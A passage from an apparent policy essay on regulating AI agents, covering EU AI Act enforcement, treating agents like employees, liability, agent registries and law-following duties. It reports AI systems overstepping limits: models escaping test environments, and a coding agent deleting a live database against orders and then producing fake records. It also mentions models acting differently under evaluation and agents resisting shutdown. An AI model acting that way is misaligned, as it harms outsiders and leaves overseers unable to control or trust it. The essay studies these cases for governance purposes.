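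*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the law's duties for advanced models already run from the start of the main training run until retirement. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office's first formal requests for information included questions about monitoring after release.

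The Act is also weak on incidents that happen during testing. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. An agent can therefore harm outsiders before it is placed on the market, which product law treats as its starting point. Even when the Act sets a clear duty, companies may not comply. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

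Closer monitoring would need more staff. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 125 people at the AI Office in late 2025, short of its goal of 140, and not all of them worked on enforcement. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 implementing the Act. By comparison, METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30 staff. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people.

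Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Its senior technical staff earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for comparable roles. Individuals also cannot sue under the Act, so if these authorities miss a breach, an injured person has to rely on other laws.

### Whether guidance and standards can adapt the Act

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council of the EU approved that law on June 29, 2026, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties will apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.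 The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, when the main transparency rules also began to apply.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. These standards are supposed to turn broad requirements, such as robustness, into methods that engineers can follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

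Supporters of the Act can argue that the delay leaves time to adapt it to agents. Their best example is the draft guidelines of May 2026, which would stop a provider from selling an agent for every purpose while calling it low-risk, and would do so without any change to the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but companies would have a much clearer answer than before. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

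The Commission also reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Adding a use would help if agents became common in a sensitive use that the list omits, but it would help less with the agent that gains access to supplier payments, because the list describes uses rather than levels of access.

The Code of Practice can deal more directly with how agents work. It already directs providers to consider autonomy, tool use and collusion between AI systems. It also suggests ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but providers decide which safeguards are appropriate, so a provider could sign the Code without adopting any of these suggestions.

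Complying with the Code also does not create a legal presumption that a provider has met the Act's requirements, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Code's rules on responsibility have a similar limit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each model provider must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. That should make it less likely that no one at the provider is responsible for a risk. But the Code does not assign any of these jobs to the separate companies that build the agent, supply its tools or set its permissions.

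In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving the focus of oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. This is a promising adaptation because regulators would look at the point where an agent's model connects to its tools, and standards could describe good controls there. But guidance and standards can only interpret and fill in duties already in the Act. Giving toolmakers a legal role, or requiring every deployer to reassess an agent when its permissions grow, would probably take another amendment.

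### Rules triggered by the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act avoid some of these problems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that both laws base heightened duties on characteristics of the developer, whereas the EU's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. Under the state laws, a large developer cannot escape these duties by describing its agent as an office assistant, and regulators do not have to decide whether the developer intended the agent to rank job applicants.

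Both state laws are narrower than the EU Act because they concentrate on large developers. A small company could build a highly capable agent on someone else's model and remain outside them, while the EU Act could still cover that company if its agent screened job applicants. The state laws also leave the supplier-payment problem largely unsolved, since a deployer can give an agent new access without changing anything about the developer.

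Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to look beyond models and systems to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does. They suggest drawing on contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern many of the settings where agents act. For instance, a payment rule could apply to every transfer an agent makes, regardless of which company built the agent or what purpose its instructions describe.

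## The case for governing agents as employees

Supporters of governing agents as employees start with decisions that a limit on an agent's spending cannot settle, such as whether a particular customer deserves a refund. Employers have always had to delegate such decisions. They give an employee a goal and some discretion, check the work, widen or narrow the employee's authority over time, and pay for harm the employee does to outsiders in the course of the job. A firm that gives software a goal and discretion is making much the same choice, so on this view it should accept much the same responsibilities.

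In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, cited by Fortune (2026), 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Freshworks' *How to onboard 'digital employees'* reports that McKinsey has announced 25,000 "digital employees" alongside its 40,000 people, and that Moderna has merged its IT and human resources departments. Calling agents employees does not commit a firm to anything, however. The case for governing them as employees depends on whether the firm also supervises them and accepts liability for them as an employer would.

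### From job description to dismissal

Two Harvard Business Review articles discuss how to manage agents. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that installing an agent differs from installing a writing tool because an agent might take a wrong action, such as sending a payment, rather than just produce wrong text. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends giving each agent a job description, explicit performance measures and a human supervisor.

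The retailer with the refund agent could follow this advice. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise’s New Hire Is an AI Agent* summarises what the job description should contain: what the agent is responsible for, where its authority stops and when it must ask a person. The retailer's version might cover late and damaged goods and require the agent to pass any complaint that mentions an injury to a person. A human clerk would read and remember the document, but for an agent somebody has to turn part of it into a prompt, which the model may fail to follow, and part into access settings, which the payment system enforces.

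The agent also needs a manager. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* makes one human owner responsible for the agent's performance, updates and compliance. Srinivasan and Wei (2026), in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, expect managing agents to become a separate job, as product management did when software companies grew.

In an example from Telang and colleagues, a customer-service employee can refund up to $500, and the system sends anything larger for approval. An agent that works through a shared service account may escape that limit and issue a $5,000 credit in one step. Telang and colleagues would give the agent its own identity and the same $500 limit as the employee. They would also put ordinary software between the model and the payment system to check each refund the agent proposes against the rules before any money moves.

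A new agent would start on probation. Telang and colleagues describe an "autonomy ladder" with four rungs. On the first, the agent writes drafts that a person reviews. On the second, it answers questions from approved company information, and on the third, it proposes actions for a person to confirm. On the top rung, it acts alone within narrow limits. A firm doesn't have to move every agent to the top. The benefits consultancy OneDigital uses AI to speed up its consultants' research, whereas Klarna has reported that its assistant handles a large share of customer chats alone, with a quick route to a human for difficult cases.

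The manager would review error rates and compliance incidents, and widen the agent's authority if the results were good. If they were bad, the manager could reduce the agent's authority or dismiss it by revoking its credentials and perhaps replacing the model.

An agent can get through probation faster than a person. A clerk might need weeks to handle 300 randomly chosen refunds, and an agent perhaps an hour, although somebody still has to check them. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would have only about a 5% chance of handling all 300 without a mistake, so if the agent makes none, the retailer can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%.

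But that confidence lasts only while the agent and the complaints stay the same. A promotion should therefore apply to a particular version of the agent, with a new probation after any major change to its model, prompt or data. The complaints can also change in ways that a random sample of past ones would not predict. If one fraudster discovers a wording that gets refunds approved, hundreds of similar complaints may follow.

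Much of this scheme is already standard in software security, including separate identities, narrow permissions and logs. The employee view adds a manager who judges the quality of the agent's decisions and a rule that the agent's authority depends on its track record.

### Four problems in one instruction

The legal and economic version of the argument explains why delegation causes trouble. Kolt takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction raises four problems familiar from human agents.

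The first is information asymmetry, where the agent has information the principal lacks. An employer cannot be sure how good a job candidate is, and may struggle to tell afterwards how well they worked. Similarly, a user cannot know beforehand whether a general-purpose agent can run a shop, and afterwards can see the profit but perhaps not how the agent made it. Agency law therefore requires human agents to tell their principals important facts, including their own breaches of duty. Kolt thinks a similar duty for AI agents is reasonable but hard to apply, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

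The second problem is authority. The instruction does not name a platform or say what the agent may sell, to whom, or with what kind of marketing. Stuart Russell, whom Kolt cites, warns that an AI system will often take to an extreme whatever its user forgot to mention. Here the agent might buy fake reviews because the user asked for profit without mentioning honesty. The Restatement sometimes requires a human agent to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to treat their principal's goals as uncertain, which should make them ask more often. But each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

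The third problem is loyalty. Human agents must not take secret commissions, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. An AI agent with no selfish aims may still fail the user, for instance by passing the shop's customer data to its developer to train new models. Kolt also imagines one company's agents negotiating for both the buyer and the seller of a product. One possible remedy is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

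An agent that is perfectly loyal to its user could still harm other people, for example by overcharging vulnerable customers if the user is happy for it to do so. Kolt therefore wants agents to serve wider social interests as well, but doesn't say how developers should weigh those interests against the user's.

The last problem is that the agent may itself delegate. The shopkeeping agent might create one agent to set prices and another to write advertisements, or pay a person to do something it cannot. In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a test designed to keep bots out. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. A firm could adopt this rule for its AI agents, but it would also have to decide whether a subagent reports problems to the agent that created it or directly to a person.

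Kolt's example is good evidence that AI agents raise the problems that employment and agency law were built to handle, but weaker evidence that the law's remedies will work, because they were designed for people.

### Making the employer pay

Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis avoid part of that difficulty by holding the firm liable. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" employee, one with too little money to pay a court award. When such an employee injures somebody, the victim can sue the employer under respondeat superior, the main form of vicarious liability. Lior would hold whoever controls an AI system liable in the same way.

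Lior argues on practical grounds that the threat of liability should fall on the principal, who can make the system safer, insure it or use it less. The victim usually cannot take precautions against somebody else's AI, and the AI has nothing to lose. Lior argues that rival comparisons, such as to products or animals, lead to the same arrangement, because each requires finding the person who controls something that cannot pay.

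Lior wants strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. This goes further than vicarious liability, under which an employer pays only if the employee did something legally wrong, such as driving carelessly. Software owes no legal duties, so a court applying vicarious liability to an AI agent would have to drop that requirement or find a substitute for it.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes a substitute, under which an algorithm counts as "employed" if a corporation exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for any harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it. The refund agent would probably meet both conditions, because the retailer sets its permissions and saves on wages. A court could then ask whether the retailer would have had to pay if a clerk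 had done the same thing.

If the agent made a mistake that a careful clerk could also have made, the retailer would pay under Lior's rule but might not under Diamantis's. Either rule would help victims who now have to prove that the software was defective or the firm was careless.

Diamantis's proposal also covers crime, where the gap in present law may be wider. Many offences require intent, and Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. A firm whose software manipulated a market might therefore escape a charge that its human traders would have faced. Diamantis (2019) would treat the firm as having the same state of mind as one whose employees had behaved that way. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, observe that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to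 corporations, even though corporations have no minds.

Equal treatment would also remove a reason to automate. Diamantis believes some corporations are replacing staff with algorithms partly to reduce liability. Lower labour costs are probably a stronger motive, but a victim's rights should not depend on whether a firm gave a job to a person or a program.

The control test has a weakness that Kolt finds in agency law generally. If liability depends on how closely a firm controls its agent, the firm can reduce its liability by supervising less. Courts could address this by asking how much control the firm could have exercised, whether or not it did. Two companies may also meet the test, because the developer and the retailer can both control and profit from the same agent. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

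Kolt finds another of the Restatement's rules more promising. It makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would give the management scheme legal force, because a retailer that let a new agent issue large refunds without probation would struggle to show that it had been careful. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

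### Where an agent differs from a member of staff

The refund agent never agreed to take the job, and it has no wages, assets or career to lose. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly supports managing agents somewhat like staff but describes several other differences between agents and human employees. Its author works for a company that builds tools for governing agents.

Employees object to bad plans. A clerk whose manager ordered refunds for every complaint would probably ask whether the manager meant it. An agent may carry out the order unless someone has told it to raise concerns. Developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, but a foolish business instruction is often not harmful enough for a model to refuse.

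Firms can also copy agents. A retailer could run a hundred copies of its refund agent, and if they shared a login, nobody could tell which copy had made a payment or whether somebody had added an unauthorised copy. O'Reilly recommends a separate identity for each running copy, tied to its task and to the person it acts for. The copies may also all misread a refund policy in the same way, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes and some would read it correctly. But a manager who finds the error can correct every copy at once, which training cannot do for a hundred clerks.

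The employee view is weakest on access. A database administrator keeps broad permissions for years because the employer has vetted the person and the work continues every day. O'Reilly argues that an agent with a similar role would receive "a role's worth of permissions for a single task's worth of work". Its access should expire when the task ends. When it acts for a person, it should be able to reach only what both it and that person are allowed to reach. Telang and colleagues also want narrow permissions, but they base them on the agent's role. The software approach is safer here, and copying staff permissions directly to agents would be a mistake.

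### Rewards and penalties

Kolt argues that the three main ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) all work less well when the agent is a machine. Incentives such as bonuses work because people want money, but a program maximises whatever its developers trained it to maximise, so a bonus would not motivate it. Developers might be able to build in a desire for money. However, that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent, because the agent would have a reason to put its own savings before its user's.

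This argument is convincing about the agent, but incentives can still work on people. The retailer can tie a manager's bonus to the agent's error rate, and a court can make the retailer pay for harm. Kolt also cites work by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira suggesting that the companies producing AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations and might train their agents accordingly.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do so because they cannot handle an unfamiliar task. If that is right, the limits of incentives do little to weaken the management scheme, since probation and graded authority are ways of finding out what a worker can do.

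But some failures do not fit this distinction. Telang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user told it to make no changes. It then generated thousands of fake records and misleading messages, which slowed the recovery. An unskilled clerk might delete a database by accident but would not normally produce fake records afterwards. Whatever caused the agent's behaviour, a manager who relied on the agent's account would have been misled.

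### Supervision at machine speed

A manager can review a clerk's refunds at the end of the day, but an agent may issue thousands in that time, across several systems, and some of its choices may be hard for a person to understand. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking humans to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". If a person has to check every step, the firm gains little from using the agent.

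Yet Kolt acknowledges that agents are easier to observe than employees in other ways. A firm can record everything an agent does, and researchers can run experiments on agents that they could not run on people. O'Reilly recommends that separate software keep a complete record, because storage costs very little compared with running the model. The record matters because a manager cannot usefully question the agent. An employee under investigation has reasons to tell the truth, including the threat of dismissal or prosecution, whereas a model may produce a confident explanation that is wrong.

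Complete records help the retailer investigate bad refunds, but they do not stop the agent from issuing a thousand of them. The retailer also needs a check before the money moves. The validation layer that Telang and colleagues propose works as fast as the agent does and can hold unusual cases for a person to review, but it can only apply fixed rules.

A second AI model might fill that gap. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent. O'Reilly similarly objects that an attacker's hidden instructions could mislead both models. Anthropic's favourable test results for Claude Code's automated check give some support to automated monitoring, but they concern a coding agent and commands that are often recognisably dangerous. Judging whether a refund was fair is harder to automate, so the retailer would still need people to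 review a random sample.

Agents work too fast for people to watch them constantly, but few managers supervise experienced staff that way. They set limits, review results and check a sample of cases, and they can do the same with agents.

### Dismissing an agent

Employees have a reason to avoid misconduct because their employer can dismiss them, sue them for losses or damage their reputation with a bad reference. Kolt argues that these sanctions do not deter an AI agent that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Developers could try to make agents value their own freedom, but such agents might resist being switched off.

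Besides acting as a deterrent, dismissal removes a worker who has caused harm, and a firm can remove an agent without notice or severance pay. Kolt warns that a business may depend on an agent too heavily to stop it, and that some agents may be able to resist a shutdown. Firms face the first problem with human staff too, and can prepare for it by keeping people who know how to do the work. The second has no close parallel in employment, because a dismissed employee cannot normally stop the firm from revoking their access.

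There are also more ordinary obstacles to shutting down an agent. O'Reilly describes an agent that shares its access key with twelve others, so revoking the key cuts off all thirteen. Tasks already under way may continue, and their effects may have spread to other systems. Giving each agent separate credentials solves only the shared-key problem.

Replacing an agent may also achieve less than replacing a clerk. If the retailer replaces its refund agent with another that runs on the same model, the new one may well make the same mistakes. The manager has to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt, the company's data or the permissions. Telang and colleagues describe a personnel agent that guides managers through a dismissal using a 2022 policy that has since changed. A new agent with access to the same files could repeat the error, so the remedy is to remove the old document.

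### Duties without employment rights

Defenders of the employee view need to carry over only the employer's duties to select workers carefully, supervise them and accept liability for the harm they cause. These duties mainly protect customers and strangers, who need that protection whether a person or a program does the work. Wages, holidays and protection from unfair dismissal exist for the worker's benefit, so defenders can leave them out. They can therefore accept the point, often made by critics, that an agent cannot have a contract, a salary or a grievance.

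Several legal scholars treat AI systems as agents without treating them as legal persons. Lior states that calling an AI system an agent gives it no human-like rights or obligations, and uses the comparison to argue against holding the system itself liable. Gervais and Nay describe AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable people and firms. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes a category of legal agents without legal personhood and would make deployers liable for wrongful harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment.

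This reply deals with most of the differences between agents and staff. An agent's lack of money strengthens the case for making the employer pay, and its lack of consent matters little if nobody is asking it to bear a duty. The reply does not explain how to translate employers' duties into rules for software. It also leaves the deployer paying for faults the developer caused, unless the deployer can recover the money from the developer. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) concludes that most available models of vicarious liability for algorithms fail to meet the criteria they should, but is optimistic that a better one is possible.

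Supporters of the software view may also ask why anyone should call this employment, since a legislature could impose strict liability on deployers, and a firm could appoint a manager for each agent, without using the word. They have a point, particularly as the word may do harm. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports an experiment in which some managers caught fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" had done the work. The retailer can give its refund agent a written role, a $500 limit and a manager who answers for its decisions, and still list it in the software inventory.

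## The case for registering agents and giving them legal duties

The retailer lists its refund agent in an inventory and names a manager who answers for it, but outsiders can see neither record. A wholesaler that gets an order from an unfamiliar agent may not know which firm sent it, or whether any firm did. Supporters of a new category want the law to make that information available, and some also want the law to place duties on the agents themselves. Many of them don't go as far as proposing legal personhood.

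Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman entities as legal persons, but it has relied on human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in that role, and making the agent a legal person would not by itself provide one.

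### What a register would record

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, contrasts agents with companies, which must register before they can do business. The register gives the name and address of somebody authorised to receive legal papers, so a person who wants to sue a company does not have to track down its shareholders. Agents have no equivalent register. The obvious person to sue is the user who sent the agent, but a supplier who has dealt only with the agent may be unable to find out who that is.

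Hadfield therefore wants legislatures to require a public link between every agent and an accountable person or business. Legislatures would still decide who is liable for harm. They could make either the user or the developer strictly liable, and an injured supplier would need to find that party in either case. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that human identity is itself a legal construct, which developed as trade and cities grew and people could no longer rely on knowing everyone they dealt with.

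Registration could also let the authorities remove agents from the market. They could revoke an agent's registration if it broke the rules or if its developer had not trained it as the law required. Revocation has little effect if everyone keeps trading with the agent, so Hadfield would require anyone who deals with an agent to check that its registration is valid. Employers already have a similar duty to check that a job applicant may work in the country. An unregistered agent could still run on its owner's computer, but no supplier or bank could lawfully do business with it.

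Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) relies on incentives instead and proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds a description of the agent. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this description covers the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it can reach and how autonomous it is. The refund agent's entry might name the retailer and record that the agent can read orders and issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. The full tier also requires a surety bond (a guarantor's promise to pay if the deployer does not) and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

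A deployer would register in return for limited liability, which also protects shareholders, who normally lose only what they invested if their company fails. A court could remove the protection if a deployer abused it, as courts occasionally do with companies. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risks of agents, so that the scheme could grow without a government mandate.

Limiting liability to encourage registration could leave victims with part of the loss. If the limit were $50,000 and the agent caused $100,000 of harm, the deployer would not have to pay the other $50,000. The bond makes payment more certain, but only the full tier requires one. A voluntary register would also miss the deployers who most need watching, because a fraudster who hopes never to be found gains nothing from limited liability.

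### How a bank would check an agent

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Suppose the retailer has a purchasing agent that needs to send $40,000 to a new supplier. Before putting the agent to work, the retailer registers it with an independent registry, which issues an identifier that Hadfield and colleagues compare to a car's number plate. The identifier means little on its own, but the registry can trace it to the responsible person or firm.

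The registry also stores a profile of the agent. The profile lists the AI models the agent runs on, the evaluations those models have been through, the company that provides the agent, and the principal it acts for. It also records what the agent may do and who authorised this.

When the agent contacts the bank, it presents its identifier, and the bank checks with the registry that the identifier is valid. For a simple enquiry the bank might stop there. For a $40,000 transfer it would probably ask for the agent's authorisation as well, and refuse if the retailer had set a limit of $10,000. A website selling newspapers might not check anything. A neutral third party would hold the retailer's name, and a court could order its release if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

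Much of the technology for registering agents exists. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, describes a registry that would issue the kind of login tokens many online services already accept.

Verification is optional in the workshop's design, and private registries could start it without a new law. That makes the design easier to introduce than a compulsory public registry, but optional verification weakens the off-switch, because a business that does not check an agent's registration will not notice that it has been revoked. Hadfield's own paper adds that private registries can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction, who may not include an inventor whose patent an agent has infringed.

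A valid identifier shows a bank who answers for an agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent is still under that party's control, because an attacker who takes over a registered agent takes over its identifier too. In the example from the six cyber security agencies, the logs looked normal because every action came from a trusted account. The recorded limit would stop the attacker from sending $40,000 but not from sending $9,000. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry system, want software to compare every significant action with the agent's recorded authority before the action takes effect. This check is close to the payment cap that supporters of the software view recommend, except that the other party to the transaction can apply it too.

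### Duties without rights

A register helps to find who is responsible after an agent has done harm. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want agents to refuse to do the harm in the first place. Suppose the retailer instructs its refund agent to tell customers they have 14 days to return faulty goods, although the law gives them 30. A human clerk would not have to obey, because agency law requires obedience only to lawful instructions. A law-following AI agent would also refuse, while remaining loyal to the retailer in everything lawful.

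O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. Some customers would want such an agent because it would have no selfish reason to give evidence against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory.

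The proposal depends on separating a "legal actor" from a legal person. A legal actor owes legal duties and can take actions that the law attributes to it, while a legal person also has rights. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents duties without rights, the reverse of how the law treats young children, whose interests it protects while expecting much less of them than of adults. The refund agent could then itself break consumer law, but it could not own property, sue the retailer or legally object to being switched off. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, compares this status to that of Spain's "entities without legal personality".

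A seemingly simpler alternative to giving agents legal duties is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI already take this approach, referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe calls the duties implied by this approach "fictive" and gives three reasons to prefer actual ones.

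First, the comparison with a human becomes strained when an agent does things no human could, such as holding hundreds of conversations at once or delegating work to copies of itself. Second, the comparison fails for rules written only for AI, because a human cannot break them. Third, actual duties would make it easier to hold deployers vicariously liable. That liability requires the employee to have done something legally wrong, a rule that Lior and Diamantis each had to find a way around. If the refund agent had a legal duty to describe customers' rights correctly, a court could find that the agent had breached it and hold the retailer liable. O'Keefe accepts that a legislature could also solve this last problem with a fictive duty, so actual duties would be tidier there but not essential.

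For wrongs that require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer it from evidence. If the text the agent had received included the 30-day rule, a court could treat the agent as knowing it. Alternatively, a legislature could write separate versions of these offences for agents, without the mental element. The second option seems better suited to preventing harm, because a customer who misses the deadline loses the refund whatever the agent "knew".

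### Agents as subjects of law in practice

Kolt argues that agents are becoming subjects of law whatever status legislators give them. A start-up founder might use one agent to research the market, another to design a prototype and a third to write a pitch for investors. The research agent may scrape websites in violation of their terms of service, the design agent may copy a patented invention, and the pitch agent may produce fraudulent forecasts. If nobody supervises them, whether the company obeys the law depends on how the agents behave.

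Authorities could deregister an agent that breaks the law, confiscate its assets or have it modified. Kolt doubts whether these sanctions, or dismissal, would deter an agent, and adds that developers may be reluctant to build in sanctions that could lose them business.

The alternative is to design agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, even when they could break it without punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this attitude the "internal point of view". Kolt considers it desirable but hard to achieve, because developers still struggle to make agents follow ordinary instructions reliably. Telling an agent to comply with the relevant law does improve its behaviour in some cases.

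An agent could also obey every law and still cause harm. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system the world's financial data and laws and tells it to maximize profit legally. The system would probably find loopholes that no human had noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents would have a strong incentive to look for such loopholes, and leave open how governments could find and close them quickly enough.

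### Refusing permission to deploy

O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents in some high-stakes settings to reach a minimum score on a test of whether they follow the law before anyone could deploy them. They argue most strongly for this requirement in government, where an agent that breaks the law, unlike an official, cannot face prosecution or lawsuits.

In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to punish an inmate for being disrespectful. The pharmacy withholds the inmate's medicine, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. Under American law, he can sue a human warden, and the state will probably cover the damages even if he cannot sue the state. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff acted on a forged note.

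A test before deployment might have kept that agent out of the prison. But Kolt warns that some models already behave differently during evaluations, and that a very capable agent could avoid obvious violations in a test while committing others that humans cannot easily detect. Passing the test would be useful evidence that an agent follows the law, but a prison would still need to monitor the agent.

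The testers would also have to decide which laws matter. O'Keefe and colleagues rank constitutional law and the core of criminal law far above jaywalking rules, and they would let an agent take some legal risks, since even lawyers are often unsure what the law requires. When the law is unclear, the agent might predict what a court would decide, but it should not be allowed to count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

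They are less certain about private firms, because requiring approval for every agent could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The law could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had persuaded them to sign. Registration could support these rules if each agent's identifier showed whether it had passed a test, because government agents could then refuse to deal with those that had not.

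### Three tiers and a customer-service agent

Rules on registration and duties need not be the same for every agent. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose sorting robots and AI agents into tiers by how deeply they are integrated into human life. An assessor scores each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions, and the pattern of scores determines its tier.

"Confined Actors" have little social involvement and would face stricter product liability and safety certification. "Socially-Aware Interactors" combine at least moderate social involvement with significant activity in other dimensions. Their makers and deployers would owe duties of care to the people who rely on them. "CPST-Integrated Agents" rate as deep on all four dimensions (cyber, physical, social and thinking) and would receive a limited form of legal personhood.

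Two assessors might score the retailer's refund agent as follows.

| Dimension | What it measures | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Use of data and decisions without human approval | Deep | Deep |
| Physical | A body that moves and acts in the world | Minimal | Minimal |
| Social | Relationships with people | Minimal, because most customers contact it once | Moderate, because it adapts to returning customers |
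| Thinking | Goals, planning and adaptation | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tier | | Confined Actor | Socially-Aware Interactor |

Both scores for the social dimension are reasonable. Ning and Ding list autonomous customer agents in the middle tier, but they also describe a customer-service chatbot that starts as a Confined Actor and moves up as its users become attached to it. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores and that the boundary between these two tiers needs to be more precise. They also say regulators should not use the scheme before studies show that different assessors agree.

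The disagreement would matter a great deal to the retailer because a Socially-Aware Interactor would have "limited operational rights", including protection against arbitrary deactivation. Ning and Ding justify these rights by the interests of people, such as an elderly person who would suffer if a company switched off their companion robot. That is a good reason to regulate companion robots, but a retailer that finds a fault in its refund agent should be able to stop it immediately. Requiring the company to give its customers notice would protect the elderly person without giving the robot any rights.

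The scheme also gives odd results for software that rarely deals with people. An agent that traded billions of dollars without speaking to anyone would be a Confined Actor, in the same tier as a program that recommends films. Ning and Ding accept that trading systems may need different definitions.

Ning and Ding's best idea is to reassess systems after major updates, after a long period of use or when users report a change. The EU AI Act bases its high-risk classification mainly on intended purpose, whereas a reassessment could reflect what an agent has become. Manufacturers would have a reason to understate how attached people are to their products, so Ning and Ding would add independent audits and let affected people challenge a classification.

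### Where the category begins

Any new category needs a legal definition of an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues define one as a system that can do anything a human can do in front of a computer, but concede that this is too demanding for a statute. A system that could do most of those things would raise nearly the same problems. A broad definition, however, can cover too much. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 covers, according to The Regulatory Review, consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools on their own to complete a task. That might include a simple assistant that finds a free hour in two calendars and sends an invitation.

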